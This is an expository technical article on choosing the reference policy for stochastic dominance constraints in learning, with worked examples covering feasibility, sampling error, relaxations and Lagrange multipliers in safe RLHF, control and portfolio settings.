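# Choosing the reference policy that a learned policy must stochastically dominate

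## What a dominance requirement is and which policies can serve as its reference

Under a dominance requirement, the whole spread of a learned system's results must be at least as good as the spread from some other way of doing the same job. The comparison it uses, stochastic dominance, comes from economics and statistics, where analysts use it to rank gambles and investments. Machine learning researchers have adopted it because an average can hide rare disasters. A self-driving car that drives slightly better than people on most days, but worse than they ever do on a few, may have a good average and would still fail a dominance test against them.

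A policy is a rule, learned from data or written by hand, that fixes what a system does in each situation. The reference policy is the one whose results the learned policy must match or beat. Results are measured as a return, where higher is better, or as a cost, where lower is better. A policy's results differ between runs because circumstances change and many policies choose partly at random. Its outcome distribution gives the probability of each level of return or cost. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) treats a policy's return as a random variable. Each run of the policy produces one draw, which is the sum of the rewards collected, with later rewards counting for less.

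Suppose a baker has a market stall. The rule for how much to bake is a policy, and the day's profit is its return. Days come in four equally likely kinds. The table gives the profit in euros under four rules, with each row ordered from that rule's worst day to its best.

| Rule | Worst day | Second worst | Second best | Best day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (the reference) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
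| Early start | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| Small batch | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 51.25 |
| Big batch | 10 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 62.50 |

The cumulative distribution function $F(z)$ gives the probability of a result no higher than $z$. Under the usual rule, $F(40)$ is one half, since two of the four kinds of day bring in €40 or less. Conversely, the quantile function $Q(q)$ gives the level that a share $q$ of outcomes falls at or below, so $Q(0.5)$ is €40.

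### First-order and second-order dominance

A return $X$ dominates a return $Y$ in the first order if its quantile function is at least as high everywhere:

$$Q_X(q) \ge Q_Y(q) \ \text{ for every } q, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad F_X(z) \le F_Y(z) \ \text{ for every } z.$$

The early start passes this test against the usual rule. The big batch fails it, although its average is €12.50 higher, because its worst day brings in €10 and the usual rule's worst day brings in €20. According to a classical result, which *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates, $X$ first-order dominates $Y$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ for every utility function $u$ that never decreases. Everyone who prefers more to less therefore finds the dominating policy at least as good. Taking $u(x)=x$ shows that its average is also at least as high.

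Cen and colleagues mention another equivalent reading, in which the outcomes of $X$ can be paired with those of $Y$ so that the outcome from $X$ is never the lower of the two. The pairing is by rank, so the paired outcomes need not come from the same day. The baker who starts early might earn €30 on a Saturday when the usual rule would have brought in €80, and the early start would still dominate. Similarly, a language model can dominate its reference over a collection of questions and still give worse answers to some of them.

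Second-order dominance is weaker. Choose a threshold $\eta$ and count how far each result falls below it, with zero for results above it. The average of these amounts is the expected shortfall, and $X$ dominates $Y$ in the second order if its expected shortfall is no larger at any threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\eta - X)_+] \le \mathbb{E}[(\eta - Y)_+] \ \text{ for every } \eta, \qquad (x)_+ = \max(x,0).$$

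The small batch dominates the usual rule in this sense but not in the first order, because it earns less on good days. At a threshold of €60, for example, its expected shortfall is €8.75, against €15 for the usual rule. The big batch again fails to dominate the usual rule, because at a threshold of €20 the usual rule has no expected shortfall and the big batch has one of €2.50. Everyone who prefers more to less and is not risk-seeking agrees with a second-order ranking. Not being risk-seeking means that an extra euro is worth no more to them when they are rich than when they are poor. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the small batch shows that the reverse does not hold. Second-order constraints are also easier to compute with. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard method rewrites them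 as linear conditions, whereas first-order constraints require yes-or-no variables.

Neither first-order nor second-order dominance ranks every pair of policies. For example, neither the big batch nor the usual rule dominates the other, and the usual rule fails to dominate because its average is lower. For costs, the inequalities reverse, so first-order dominance means that the learned policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at any quantile, and second-order dominance means that its expected excess above any threshold is no larger.

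### The constrained problem

Dominance seldom serves as the goal itself. It usually stands beside a goal, as a constraint:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \ f(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z_\pi \succeq_k Z_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of available policies, $f$ is the objective, $Z_\pi$ and $Z_{\text{ref}}$ are the returns of the learned policy and the reference, and $k$ is the order of dominance, either 1 or 2. *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) introduced problems of this kind and derived conditions for a solution to be optimal. In finance the reference is typically a market index or an existing portfolio, as in *Portfolio Optimization with Risk Control by Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2010). The formula uses only the distribution of the reference's returns, so a long enough list of recorded outcomes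 can serve as the reference even if the policy that produced them can no longer be run.

The objective and the constraint may concern different things, such as the helpfulness of a language model's answers and the harm in them, or different stretches of time. In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain (2012) applied second-order constraints to sequential decisions and showed that linear programming can solve the resulting problem. Their constraint applies to the long-run distribution of reward per step. Two policies can have the same distribution even if one spreads out its bad steps and the other concentrates them in a single ruinous run, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that whole runs will go well.

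A fixed reference sets a minimum but does not rank the policies that meet it. Suppose the baker finds two more rules, one earning 30, 50, 70 or 90 euros and the other 40, 50, 65 or 85. Both dominate the usual rule and average €60, so a baker who maximises average profit under the constraint has no reason to prefer either, although every risk-averse person would take the second. Cen and colleagues object to fixed references for this reason.

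Designers can make the requirement stricter with a margin, the amount by which the learned policy must beat the reference, or looser with a tolerance, the amount by which it may fall short and still pass. Clinical researchers call this tolerance a non-inferiority margin. With a margin of €5 at every quantile, the early start would fail because it only equals the usual rule on the second-worst day and the best day. With a tolerance of €10, the big batch would pass.

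Some training methods apply the margin to a total. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the gaps at the quantiles where a language model's cost is lower than the reference's, and requires the sum to reach a set threshold. The paper points out that a large sum does not by itself certify dominance, because it leaves out the quantiles where the learned policy is worse. By the same arithmetic, the big batch gains €20 at three of its four quantile levels, which averages to €15 over all four, so it would pass a €10 threshold even though its worst day is poorer.

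A constraint is feasible if at least one available policy satisfies it. It binds if removing it would change the chosen policy, and its slack is how far the chosen policy is from violating it. If the baker chose the rule with the highest average from the four in the table, she would take the big batch. A first-order constraint excludes the big batch and leaves the early start as the best permitted rule, so the constraint binds. The early start has a slack of €10 on the worst day and none on the second worst. If the big batch earned €20 on its worst day, it would satisfy the constraint, which would then no longer bind.

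Reinforcement learning for language models often also penalizes the learned model for moving away from a starting model, which the formulas also call the reference. The penalty depends on the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. It keeps the learned model's behaviour close to the starting model's but doesn't set a minimum for its results, whereas a dominance constraint compares results regardless of how far the behaviour has moved. Chittepu and colleagues use one model in both roles.

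### Four candidates for the reference

Human demonstrators are the natural reference where a machine takes over a task that people already do. Engineers score recordings of people driving, steering a robot arm or answering questions on the same scale as the machine's results. These recordings are finite, and a short record provides the least information about rare bad outcomes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a method for inferring the reward an expert was pursuing, compares the expert's return distribution with that of learned policies. It penalises violations of first-order dominance during training because the full relation is usually too hard to enforce directly.

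Whether a learner can reproduce what the people did depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that has only the recordings and cannot practise or ask for more. Earlier theory had shown that for discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, small copying errors add up at most polynomially with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system damps disturbances on its own and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. Their proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the recordings, and any simple, smooth policy that fits the recordings makes one of the two unstable.

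Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the paper's simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the growth of errors. If the system itself is unstable, though, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth. These results concern the gap in average cost, not the whole distribution, but they still matter for dominance because a policy with a worse average than the reference cannot dominate it in either order.

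The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is a language model that developers have trained to copy example answers, and reinforcement learning usually starts from it. Outcome data for this reference are easy to collect. Chittepu and colleagues use the SFT model as their reference. They draw answers from it, score each one with a cost model trained on human judgements of harm, and compute the quantiles of the scores. The learner can also reproduce the reference, since it begins as an exact copy. The weakness of this approach is that lower scores mean less harm only to the extent that the cost model is accurate.

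A previously deployed version has a record from real use, and developers who kept the version can run it again on new tests. The record reflects the users and conditions of its time, which may have changed. A successor that starts from the old version's parameters can reproduce its behaviour, but one with a different design or sensors may only be able to approximate it.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a European code for developers of general-purpose AI models, uses a related idea. An earlier model may count as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it was on the market before the code was published or has passed through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. A new model can then qualify as similarly safe or safer if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are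 no higher than the reference model's, with a small tolerance for negligible error. The code compares capability scores rather than outcome distributions. If a model loses its reference status, the version of the code in the *AI Act Documents* gives the developer six months to find another or to carry out the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

A hand-built safe controller is a rule that engineers write, such as one that brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below a fixed distance. They can run it in simulation or on a test track as often as they like, and for simple systems they can calculate its worst results. The learner reproduces the controller exactly if the design lets it hand control over to the written rule, and otherwise has to approximate it.

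The simplest such rule is to do nothing, and it can be hard to beat. In the system that Simchowitz and colleagues built for their simulations, leaving the controls at zero gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every policy learned from demonstrations. How demanding a passive reference is depends on the measure. A policy that keeps a car in the garage is very hard to beat on crashes but easy to beat on journeys completed.

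Dominating a weak reference proves little, since a policy can outperform a poor driver at every quantile and still be unsafe on the road. Dominating a strong reference would prove more, but may not be achievable. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) calls dominance a tight requirement in practice, because outcomes that dominate a given benchmark are often difficult to find. As the learner improves during training, a constraint that used to exclude bad policies may no longer exclude any policy the learner would choose, and one that every early policy failed may become achievable. The problem is to choose a reference that the learner can dominate but that still affects what it does.

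## What the choice of reference implies for feasibility and for the strength of the guarantee

Every outcome distribution dominates itself, because the definitions allow equality at every quantile and every threshold. So if the learner can reproduce the reference, at least one available policy satisfies the constraint; otherwise, there may be none.

### References the learner can and cannot reproduce

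Hu and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities*, use this fact to ensure that their problem has a solution. Their investor has a fixed budget and must end up with wealth that dominates a benchmark. They assume that the budget covers the benchmark's price, so the investor can always buy it. But the investor may have few other options. If the budget only just covers the cheapest way of obtaining the benchmark's distribution, an investor under a first-order constraint has to buy exactly that, because raising any quantile costs money and the constraint doesn't allow lowering another quantile to pay for it.

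Copying the reference policy guarantees feasibility only if the copy is exact and the constraint has no margin. No policy beats itself by a positive amount, so a designer who adds a margin has to show separately that some policy achieves it. A copy that is slightly worse than the reference at even one quantile also fails, unless the designer adds a small tolerance.

When there are several references, being able to reproduce each one also does not guarantee feasibility. Lakshmanan and colleagues allow a set of benchmarks, and the chosen outcome must dominate all of them. The baker with the market stall could follow either the usual rule or the big batch, so each alone gives a feasible constraint. To dominate both in the first order, a rule would have to earn at least €20, €60, €80 and €100 from the worst day to the best, and none of the baker's four rules does.

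An outside reference is not guaranteed to be attainable. Dentcheva and Yi (2025) point out in *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* that a decision maker may choose an ideal benchmark that turns out to be unattainable, and they give the design of radiation therapy as an example. A recording of human demonstrators proves that they achieved certain outcomes, but the learner may be unable to do the same if the machine has poorer sensors or cannot copy their continuous movements accurately.

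### What a dominating policy has to match

First-order dominance compares all quantiles, so a dominating policy's worst case, average and best case are all at least as good as the reference's.

For second-order dominance it helps to replace the expected shortfall with an equivalent condition on the quantile function:

$$\int_0^t Q_X(q)\,dq \;\ge\; \int_0^t Q_Y(q)\,dq \quad\text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

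Dividing both sides by $t$ gives each policy's average over its worst share $t$ of outcomes, and the learner's average must be at least as high as the reference's for every $t$. This compares the overall averages at $t=1$ and the worst cases as $t$ shrinks towards zero. No value of $t$ isolates the best outcomes, so a policy can dominate in the second order even if its best case is lower than the reference's, as the baker's small batch did.

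These conditions are quick to check, but meeting them does not establish dominance. Suppose the reference earns 2, 5 or 9 and the learner earns 2, 4 or 12, each with equal probability. The learner has the same worst case, a better best case and a higher average. It still fails first-order dominance because its middle outcome is 4 and the reference's is 5, and it fails second-order dominance because its two worst outcomes add up to 6 and the reference's add up to 7.

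The worst-case condition is the hardest to avoid. Lakshmanan and colleagues note that dominance becomes less restrictive as the order rises to the third and beyond. In the limit it compares only the worst outcomes, so a learner with a poorer worst case than its reference fails at every order, whatever it gains elsewhere.

### References with one or two possible outcomes

Suppose the reference always earns the same amount $c$. Its quantile function equals $c$ everywhere, so a policy that dominates it in the first order has no quantile below $c$. Second-order dominance leads to the same place. At the threshold $\eta=c$ the reference has no expected shortfall, so the learner may have none either:

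$$X \succeq_1 c \iff X \succeq_2 c \iff \Pr(X<c)=0.$$

If the reference earns the same return in every run, a learner can dominate it only by never earning less. A learner that earns twice as much as the reference in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a cent less in the remaining one does not dominate it. Second-order dominance imposes the same requirement.

No finite number of test runs can establish such a floor. If a policy falls below $c$ with probability $p$, the probability that it completes $n$ runs without doing so is $(1-p)^n$. So 1,000 clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 0.3%. Designers who promise a floor need an argument based on how the system is built, such as a physical limit on its speed.

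A constant is the simplest case of a more general shortcut. Burtscheidt and Claus (2019), in *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty*, note that if a benchmark has finitely many outcomes, first-order dominance reduces to finitely many constraints on probabilities. They work with costs. For returns with the reference values $y_1<\dots<y_m$, the constraints are

$$\Pr(X<y_j)\le \Pr(Y<y_j), \qquad j=1,\dots,m.$$

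The learner must fall short of each value on the reference's list no more often than the reference does.

With pass/fail outcomes, these constraints reduce to one. Let a success count as 1 and a failure as 0, and let $p$ be the probability of success. The expected shortfall at any threshold $\eta$ between 0 and 1 is $\eta(1-p)$, so dominance of either order holds exactly when the learner's success rate is at least as high as the reference's. Any two references can then be compared by their success rates, because the mean determines the whole outcome distribution.

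An experiment that reports only success rates is therefore a full test of dominance if success and failure are the only differences that matter. Often other differences matter too, because success is defined by a threshold on a more detailed result. For example, a collision at walking pace and one at motorway speed both count as failures. If engineers distinguish safe journeys, minor accidents and severe accidents, first-order dominance requires that neither severe accidents nor accidents overall are more frequent than under the reference policy. A system that halves the number of accidents but makes severe ones more common would fail this test, even though it would pass one based only on success rates.

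### One learner against four references

Suppose a learner earns 4, 6 or 8 points with equal probability, for an average of 6. Each of the four candidate references also has three equally likely outcomes, so the second-order test can be done by comparing running totals of the outcomes, added from worst to best. The learner's running totals are 4, 10 and 18.

| Reference | Outcomes | Average | Running totals | Learner dominates in first order? | In second order? |
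|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe controller | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5, 10, 15 | No | No |
| Human demonstrator | 2, 5, 9 | 5.33 | 2, 7, 16 | No | Yes |
| SFT model | 1, 4, 7 | 4.00 | 1, 5, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Previous version | 3, 6, 8 | 5.67 | 3, 9, 17 | Yes | Yes |

A reference's average is a poor guide to how hard it is to dominate. The controller has a lower average than the demonstrator and the previous version, yet it is the only reference that the learner fails to dominate in either order, because the controller never earns less than 5 and the learner sometimes earns 4.

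The learner beats the demonstrator at the two lower quantiles and falls short only at the top, where it scores 8 and the demonstrator scores 9. Someone who cares only about reaching 9 would prefer the demonstrator, who does so in a third of runs, while the learner never does. Whether this should rule out the learner depends on how much exceptional results are worth in the task. An exceptionally smooth car journey is worth little more than a normal one, but an exceptionally good research idea may be worth more than all the ordinary ones together.

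The learner beats the SFT model by 3, 2 and 1 points, so it has slack at every quantile. It beats the previous version by 1 point at the bottom and equals it at the other two quantiles, so under a first-order constraint it could not give up anything at those two. Under a second-order constraint, it could use its advantage at the bottom to offset a loss higher up. For example, a policy earning 4, 5 and 8 has running totals of 4, 9 and 17, which are just high enough to satisfy that constraint against the previous version. A gain at the top, however, never compensates for a loss at the bottom.

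If users know only that a policy has passed, their guarantee is no stronger than the reference's own distribution. A policy that first-order dominates the SFT model never earns less than 1, and earns less than 4 in at most a third of runs. With the previous version as the reference, those levels rise to 3 and 6. With the controller, the policy never earns less than 5, but the result doesn't show how often it earns more. A policy that earned exactly 1, 4 and 7 would also pass against the SFT model, as the learner does.

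### Stronger references and incomparable ones

Dominance is transitive, as Lakshmanan and colleagues note, so a policy that dominates a reference also dominates everything the reference dominates. A stronger reference therefore gives a wider guarantee but leaves fewer policies to choose from, since every policy that dominates it also dominates a weaker one.

In the example, the previous version dominates the SFT model in the first order and the demonstrator in the second. A learner that has passed against the previous version therefore dominates both in the same orders, and the developers don't need to test it against them separately.

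The controller does not fit into this ranking. Its worst outcome is better than the previous version's, 5 against 3, but its average is lower, so neither has first- or second-order dominance over the other. The same is true of the controller and the demonstrator. More data would not settle which is the stronger reference, because the answer depends on how much weight to give the worst case. A designer can choose that weight or require the learner to dominate both references.

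Requiring a policy to dominate both the controller and the demonstrator is demanding. For first-order dominance, the policy has to match the better of the two at every quantile, so its returns must be at least 5, 5 and 9. For second-order dominance, returns of 5, 5 and 6 are enough. The learner meets neither requirement, although its average return of 6 is higher than the 5.33 average of a policy with returns of 5, 5 and 6.

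Transitivity holds only for exact comparisons. If each comparison has a tolerance of 1 point, a policy two updates away from the original reference can be 2 points worse than that reference, so tolerances can accumulate over a series of updates.

### A long upper tail and a lucky record

The demonstrator may really reach 9 in a third of runs. In that case the first-order constraint requires something that people achieve, and a designer who doesn't value it can switch to the second-order constraint. Or the designer may have only a few recordings, one of which happened to go very well. Switching doesn't fix this, because the second-order constraint still depends on the demonstrator's average and worst case, and a small sample can make both look better than they are.

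The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a record can mislead. Let $F$ be the true cumulative distribution function and $\hat F_n$ the one computed from $n$ independent runs. Then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_z |\hat F_n(z)-F(z)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is about 0.043 for 1,000 runs, 0.14 for 100 and 0.30 for 20. With 1,000 runs, if 10% of the recorded outcomes lie below some level, the true share is between 5.7% and 14.3%, with 95% confidence that applies to all levels at once.

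This band is least useful at the bottom of the distribution, where safety constraints matter most. With 1,000 runs, it allows for up to 4.3% of outcomes being worse than any recorded. A calculation for the lowest recorded outcome alone reduces that to about 0.3%, which is still one run in 330.

Usually the designer has to estimate the learner's distribution as well. With 1,000 runs of each policy and 95% confidence in both bands together, each band has a half-width of about 0.047. If the learner's recorded outcomes first-order dominate the reference's, then at that confidence level the learner's true probability of falling at or below any given level exceeds the reference's by at most 0.094. The designer cannot establish exact dominance from these bands, because below the lowest recorded outcome they are consistent with a probability of 0.047 for the learner and zero for the reference.

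Because of sampling error, even a policy that reproduces the reference exactly can fail the dominance constraint. Suppose outcomes vary continuously and the reference is a finite record of them. The worst recorded outcome is then almost certainly better than the worst the policy can produce, so the policy's true distribution fails to dominate its own record in either order. Comparing two records has a similar problem. If testers run the reference and an exact copy $n$ times each, all orderings of the $2n$ results are equally likely, and the chance that the copy comes out ahead at every rank is $1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 runs each, the copy would pass a test with no tolerance about once in a thousand attempts. Developers who use the SFT model as the reference therefore need an allowance for sampling error, even though training starts from a perfect copy.

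Dai and colleagues saw the effect of small samples in an experiment with portfolios of 20, 50 and 100 NASDAQ stocks. They gave older solution methods between 32 and 512 samples from a model of daily returns, then checked the resulting portfolios against actual returns since 2015. In a few cases the older methods found portfolios with higher returns than the paper's own method did, but those portfolios violated the dominance constraint at many more thresholds. Larger samples generally reduced the violations, but not reliably in a second problem, which assigned customer demand to warehouses and had a more complicated distribution with several peaks.

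Choosing the reference by its record biases its measured average upward. Suppose five earlier versions are equally good, and the developers pick the one with the highest measured average. The largest of five independent standard normal variables averages about 1.16, so the winner will on average look about 1.16 standard errors better than it is. If all five versions earn 3, 6 or 8 and the developers run each of them 25 times, the standard error is 0.41. The winner then appears to average about 6.14, although its true average is 5.67. The learner's true average is 6, so it will more often than not appear worse than a version that it dominates.

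Rerunning the selected version and discarding the earlier results removes this bias. This precaution matters even more when developers select the learner. If they test five learners and keep the one that looks best, the error favours the learner, and they may accept a policy that does not dominate the reference.

### When no available policy qualifies

Portfolio theory suggests a way to interpret an empty feasible set. Xu (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, studies investors who avoid risk when facing losses and seek it when facing gains. Under the Markowitz criterion, one portfolio dominates another if all such investors find it at least as good. Xu concludes that if no available portfolio dominates the benchmark, the benchmark is the best investment for at least some of these investors.

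The same reading makes sense for the controller in the example. Someone who wants to reach 5 points and has no use for more would value the controller's outcomes at 5 and the learner's at 4, 5 and 5. That person is not risk-seeking and has a good reason to keep the controller.

If no available policy dominates the reference, then for each policy somebody prefers the reference, but different people might object to different policies. In general, we need a further condition to conclude that a single person prefers the reference to all of them. A minimax argument shows that such a person exists if the designer can choose among finitely many policies by a random draw before each run and no such draw dominates the reference either.

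Xu's own data show the opposite case. In each of 59 overlapping three-year periods between 1964 and 2024, some combination of 49 industries dominated the benchmark, an index of all US shares. In most periods the combination's return was roughly 0.75% to 1.75% higher. However, the method chose the industry weights using the same 36 months it used to test for dominance. Some of the advantage may therefore be luck from picking the best-looking of many candidates, and an investor at the start of a period could not have known the weights.

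Keeping the reference is practical only if engineers can deploy it, as they can with a safe controller but not with an ideal distribution that no treatment plan achieves.

Developers also need to know whether the feasible set is empty. Dentcheva and Yi's method can establish this when the objective is convex and the outcomes are concave in the decision. It adds a penalty to the objective for any distance from dominance. If the best solution still falls short of dominance under a large enough penalty, no feasible solution exists. Neural networks do not meet the convexity and concavity conditions, so when training fails to produce a policy that satisfies the constraint, developers cannot tell from that alone whether none exists or training failed to find one.

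### Loosening the requirement

Moving from first-order to second-order dominance gives up any guarantee about the best outcomes. It helps the learner when the reference is the demonstrator, but not when it is the controller. It can also leave much more room for improvement, as Dai and colleagues found in a portfolio problem with eight assets and 22 years of returns. The reference divided the money equally among the assets and had an expected return of 10.6%. It was one of the available portfolios, so both constraints were feasible. The highest expected return was 10.65% among portfolios that dominated it in the first order and 11.00% among those that dominated it in the second order.

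The effect of a tolerance depends on whether it applies to outcomes or to probabilities. With the controller as the reference, the learner needs a tolerance of 1 point on outcomes, which lowers the floor from 5 to 4. A tolerance on probabilities would have to be one third, which allows a third of runs to fall below 5 by any amount.

Finance researchers have developed approximate forms of dominance along these lines. *New approximate stochastic dominance approaches for Enhanced Indexation models* (Cesarone and Puerto, 2024) introduces a rule that implies an established criterion called "almost" second-order dominance. In the paper's tests, portfolios chosen with the help of this rule outperformed several widely used strategies based on second-order dominance. Researchers working with human demonstrations use subdominance, a graded measure of how far a behaviour is from beating a demonstration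 on every cost feature by a set margin.

Dentcheva and Yi look for the smallest relaxation that makes a second-order constraint feasible. They measure how far a learner's distribution is from the nearest one that dominates the reference, where distance is the average change in outcome needed to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that it equals the largest excess of the learner's expected shortfall over the reference's:

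$$d(X,Y)=\max\Big(0,\ \sup_{\eta}\big\{\mathbb{E}[(\eta-X)_+]-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-Y)_+]\big\}\Big).$$

The learner's expected shortfall exceeds the controller's by the most at $\eta=5$, where the learner's is one third and the controller's is zero, so the distance is one third of a point. The nearest dominating distribution has outcomes 5, 6 and 8, which raises the worst outcome by one point and leaves the other two unchanged.

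Because the distance is an average, it can be small even when a policy occasionally loses heavily. A policy that earns 5 points in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 28.3 points in the other is also about one third of a point from dominating the controller. A designer who accepts a distance of one third to admit the learner also admits this policy, unless a separate limit on the worst case excludes it.

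Dentcheva and Yi tested their method on a plan for sending emergency supplies from two centres to three disaster areas, with 2,700 scenarios for demand and damaged routes. The plan that ignored the benchmark had an average cost of 2,837 and a distance of 20 from dominance. As they raised the penalty on this distance, the plan approached the benchmark and became more expensive. It reached full second-order dominance at an average cost of 2,948, an increase of about 4%.

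A repeat of the experiment used a benchmark that no plan could dominate. Ignoring the benchmark left a distance of 79.7 at the same average cost of 2,837. A moderate penalty reduced the distance to 45.2 but raised the average cost to 2,923. The remaining distance was exactly the amount by which the plan's average cost exceeded the benchmark's. Reducing the plan's most expensive outcomes had made it too expensive on average. When no policy can dominate the benchmark, the size of the penalty determines which part of the requirement the final policy violates, so the designer has to choose the penalty with that in mind.

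The designer can also reshape the reference. Capping the demonstrator's outcomes at 8 turns 2, 5 and 9 into 2, 5 and 8, which the learner dominates in the first order. Lowering the controller's worst outcome to 4 gives 4, 5 and 5, which the learner also dominates. But a reshaped reference no longer describes what any person or machine has done, so passing no longer means being as good as the demonstrator or the controller. A designer who has already seen the learner's results can also easily adjust the reference until the learner passes, and the test then provides no evidence. Fixing the cap before training, for a reason based on the task, prevents this.

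If the reference can still be run, the designer can keep the constraint and enlarge the set of policies. Suppose the system can recognise the situations in which the learner would earn 4 and switch to the controller, which earns 5 there. The combined policy earns 5, 6 and 8 and first-order dominates the controller. Similarly, in Hu and Liu's solution for investors, the investor follows the unconstrained strategy in good market states and falls back on the benchmark's quantiles in bad ones.

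Hu and Liu assume a market in which the investor can buy any pattern of payoffs across the possible states. A robot or a language model has to detect a bad state in time to hand over, and the outcomes of any bad states it misses remain in the lower tail. Random handover can't replace detection. If a coin toss before each run decides between the learner and the controller, the combined policy still earns 4 in one run out of six, so it fails to dominate the controller.

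## How a dominance constraint stops binding without notice

A feasible constraint stops affecting what the learner does once every policy that training would choose anyway satisfies it. Developers can easily miss this change because the policy keeps passing the check.

### The multiplier as an added utility function

A Lagrangian moves a constraint into the objective as a penalty. A second-order constraint sets one condition for every threshold, so the penalty needs a weight for every threshold. Let $\mu$ assign these weights, none of them negative, to the thresholds $\eta$ between $a$ and $b$. In the form that Dai and colleagues use, the Lagrangian is

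$$\Lambda(\pi,\mu)=f(\pi)-\int_a^b \Big\{\mathbb{E}[(\eta-Z_\pi)_+]-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-Z_{\text{ref}})_+]\Big\}\,d\mu(\eta).$$

The expression in braces is the learner's expected shortfall minus the reference's. It is positive wherever the learner violates the constraint, and the penalty then lowers the objective. The weights $\mu$ are the multiplier.

For a single return $x$, adding up the weighted shortfalls over all thresholds gives a function

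$$u(x)=-\int_a^b(\eta-x)_+\,d\mu(\eta),$$

and changing the order of averaging and adding turns the Lagrangian into

$$f(\pi)+\mathbb{E}[u(Z_\pi)]-\mathbb{E}[u(Z_{\text{ref}})].$$

Each term $-(\eta-x)_+$ rises until $x$ reaches $\eta$ and is flat after that. So $u$ never decreases and never gets steeper, which means it could be the utility function of someone who prefers more to less and is not risk-seeking. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved that the multipliers of second-order constraints are functions of this kind. Since the last term does not depend on the learner, training under the constraint is equivalent to maximising the original objective plus one extra utility function. The result requires a convex problem and at least one policy with strictly less expected shortfall than the reference at every threshold in the range.

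Take the learner that earns 4, 6 or 8 points with equal probability. Suppose that training can lower its worst outcome by $x$ points, for any $x$ up to 3, and raise its best outcome by $4x/3$ in exchange. The outcomes are then $4-x$, 6 and $8+4x/3$, with an average of $6+x/9$. A learner that maximises its average chooses $x=3$, and its outcomes become 1, 6 and 12.

With the previous version (3, 6, 8) as the reference, a second-order constraint stops the learner at $x=1$, where it earns 3, 6 or 9.33. A weight of one third on the threshold 6 produces this result by adding $-\tfrac13(6-z)_+$ to the utility of a return $z$. A point lost below 6 now lowers utility by 4/3, which equals the gain at the top, so the learner no longer benefits from the trade. The weight is also the constraint's multiplier, so allowing slightly more expected shortfall at every threshold would raise the average return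 by a third of the extra amount.

First-order constraints have multipliers too. *Optimization Under First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczynski) showed that these are utility functions made of flat steps, which reward the learner for reaching certain levels and ignore gains between them. *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) found that when second-order constraints are written in terms of quantiles, their multipliers depend on an outcome's rank. In the example, such a multiplier adds a third to the weight of the worst outcome, whatever its level.

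### What happens when the learner passes everywhere

At the optimum, the weighted differences in expected shortfall add up to zero:

$$\int_a^b \Big\{\mathbb{E}[(\eta-Z_\pi)_+]-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-Z_{\text{ref}})_+]\Big\}\,d\mu(\eta)=0.$$

This condition is called complementary slackness. When a policy satisfies the constraint, no difference is positive and no weight is negative, so the weights can be positive only at thresholds where the two expected shortfalls are equal. If the learner has strictly less expected shortfall than the reference at every threshold from $a$ to $b$, all the weights are zero and only $f(\pi)$ remains. In a convex problem, the learner could then have chosen the same policy without the constraint.

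The range of thresholds has to start above the reference's worst outcome. At lower thresholds the reference has no expected shortfall, so no policy can have strictly less. Cen and colleagues restrict their thresholds to an interval partly to avoid comparing zero with zero.

At each step, the algorithm of Dai and colleagues finds the thresholds at which a batch of sampled outcomes violates the constraint, and it corrects the policy only for those thresholds. If it finds none, the update follows the original objective alone.

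Now let the SFT model (1, 4, 7) be the reference. The learner can move from 4, 6 and 8 to 1, 6 and 12 while the multiplier stays at zero. It dominates the SFT model in both orders at every step, so the check passes each time, even though its worst outcome falls from 4 to 1 as its average rises from 6 to 6.33. The new policy fails in both orders against the previous version, because its worst outcome is 1 and the previous version's is 3.

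The SFT reference would bind if training could push $x$ beyond 3, and it would keep the worst outcome from falling below 1. With the human demonstrator (2, 5, 9) as the reference, the worst outcome could not have fallen below 2, and with the previous version, it could not have fallen below 3. The learner can't dominate the safe controller (5, 5, 5) at any value of $x$.

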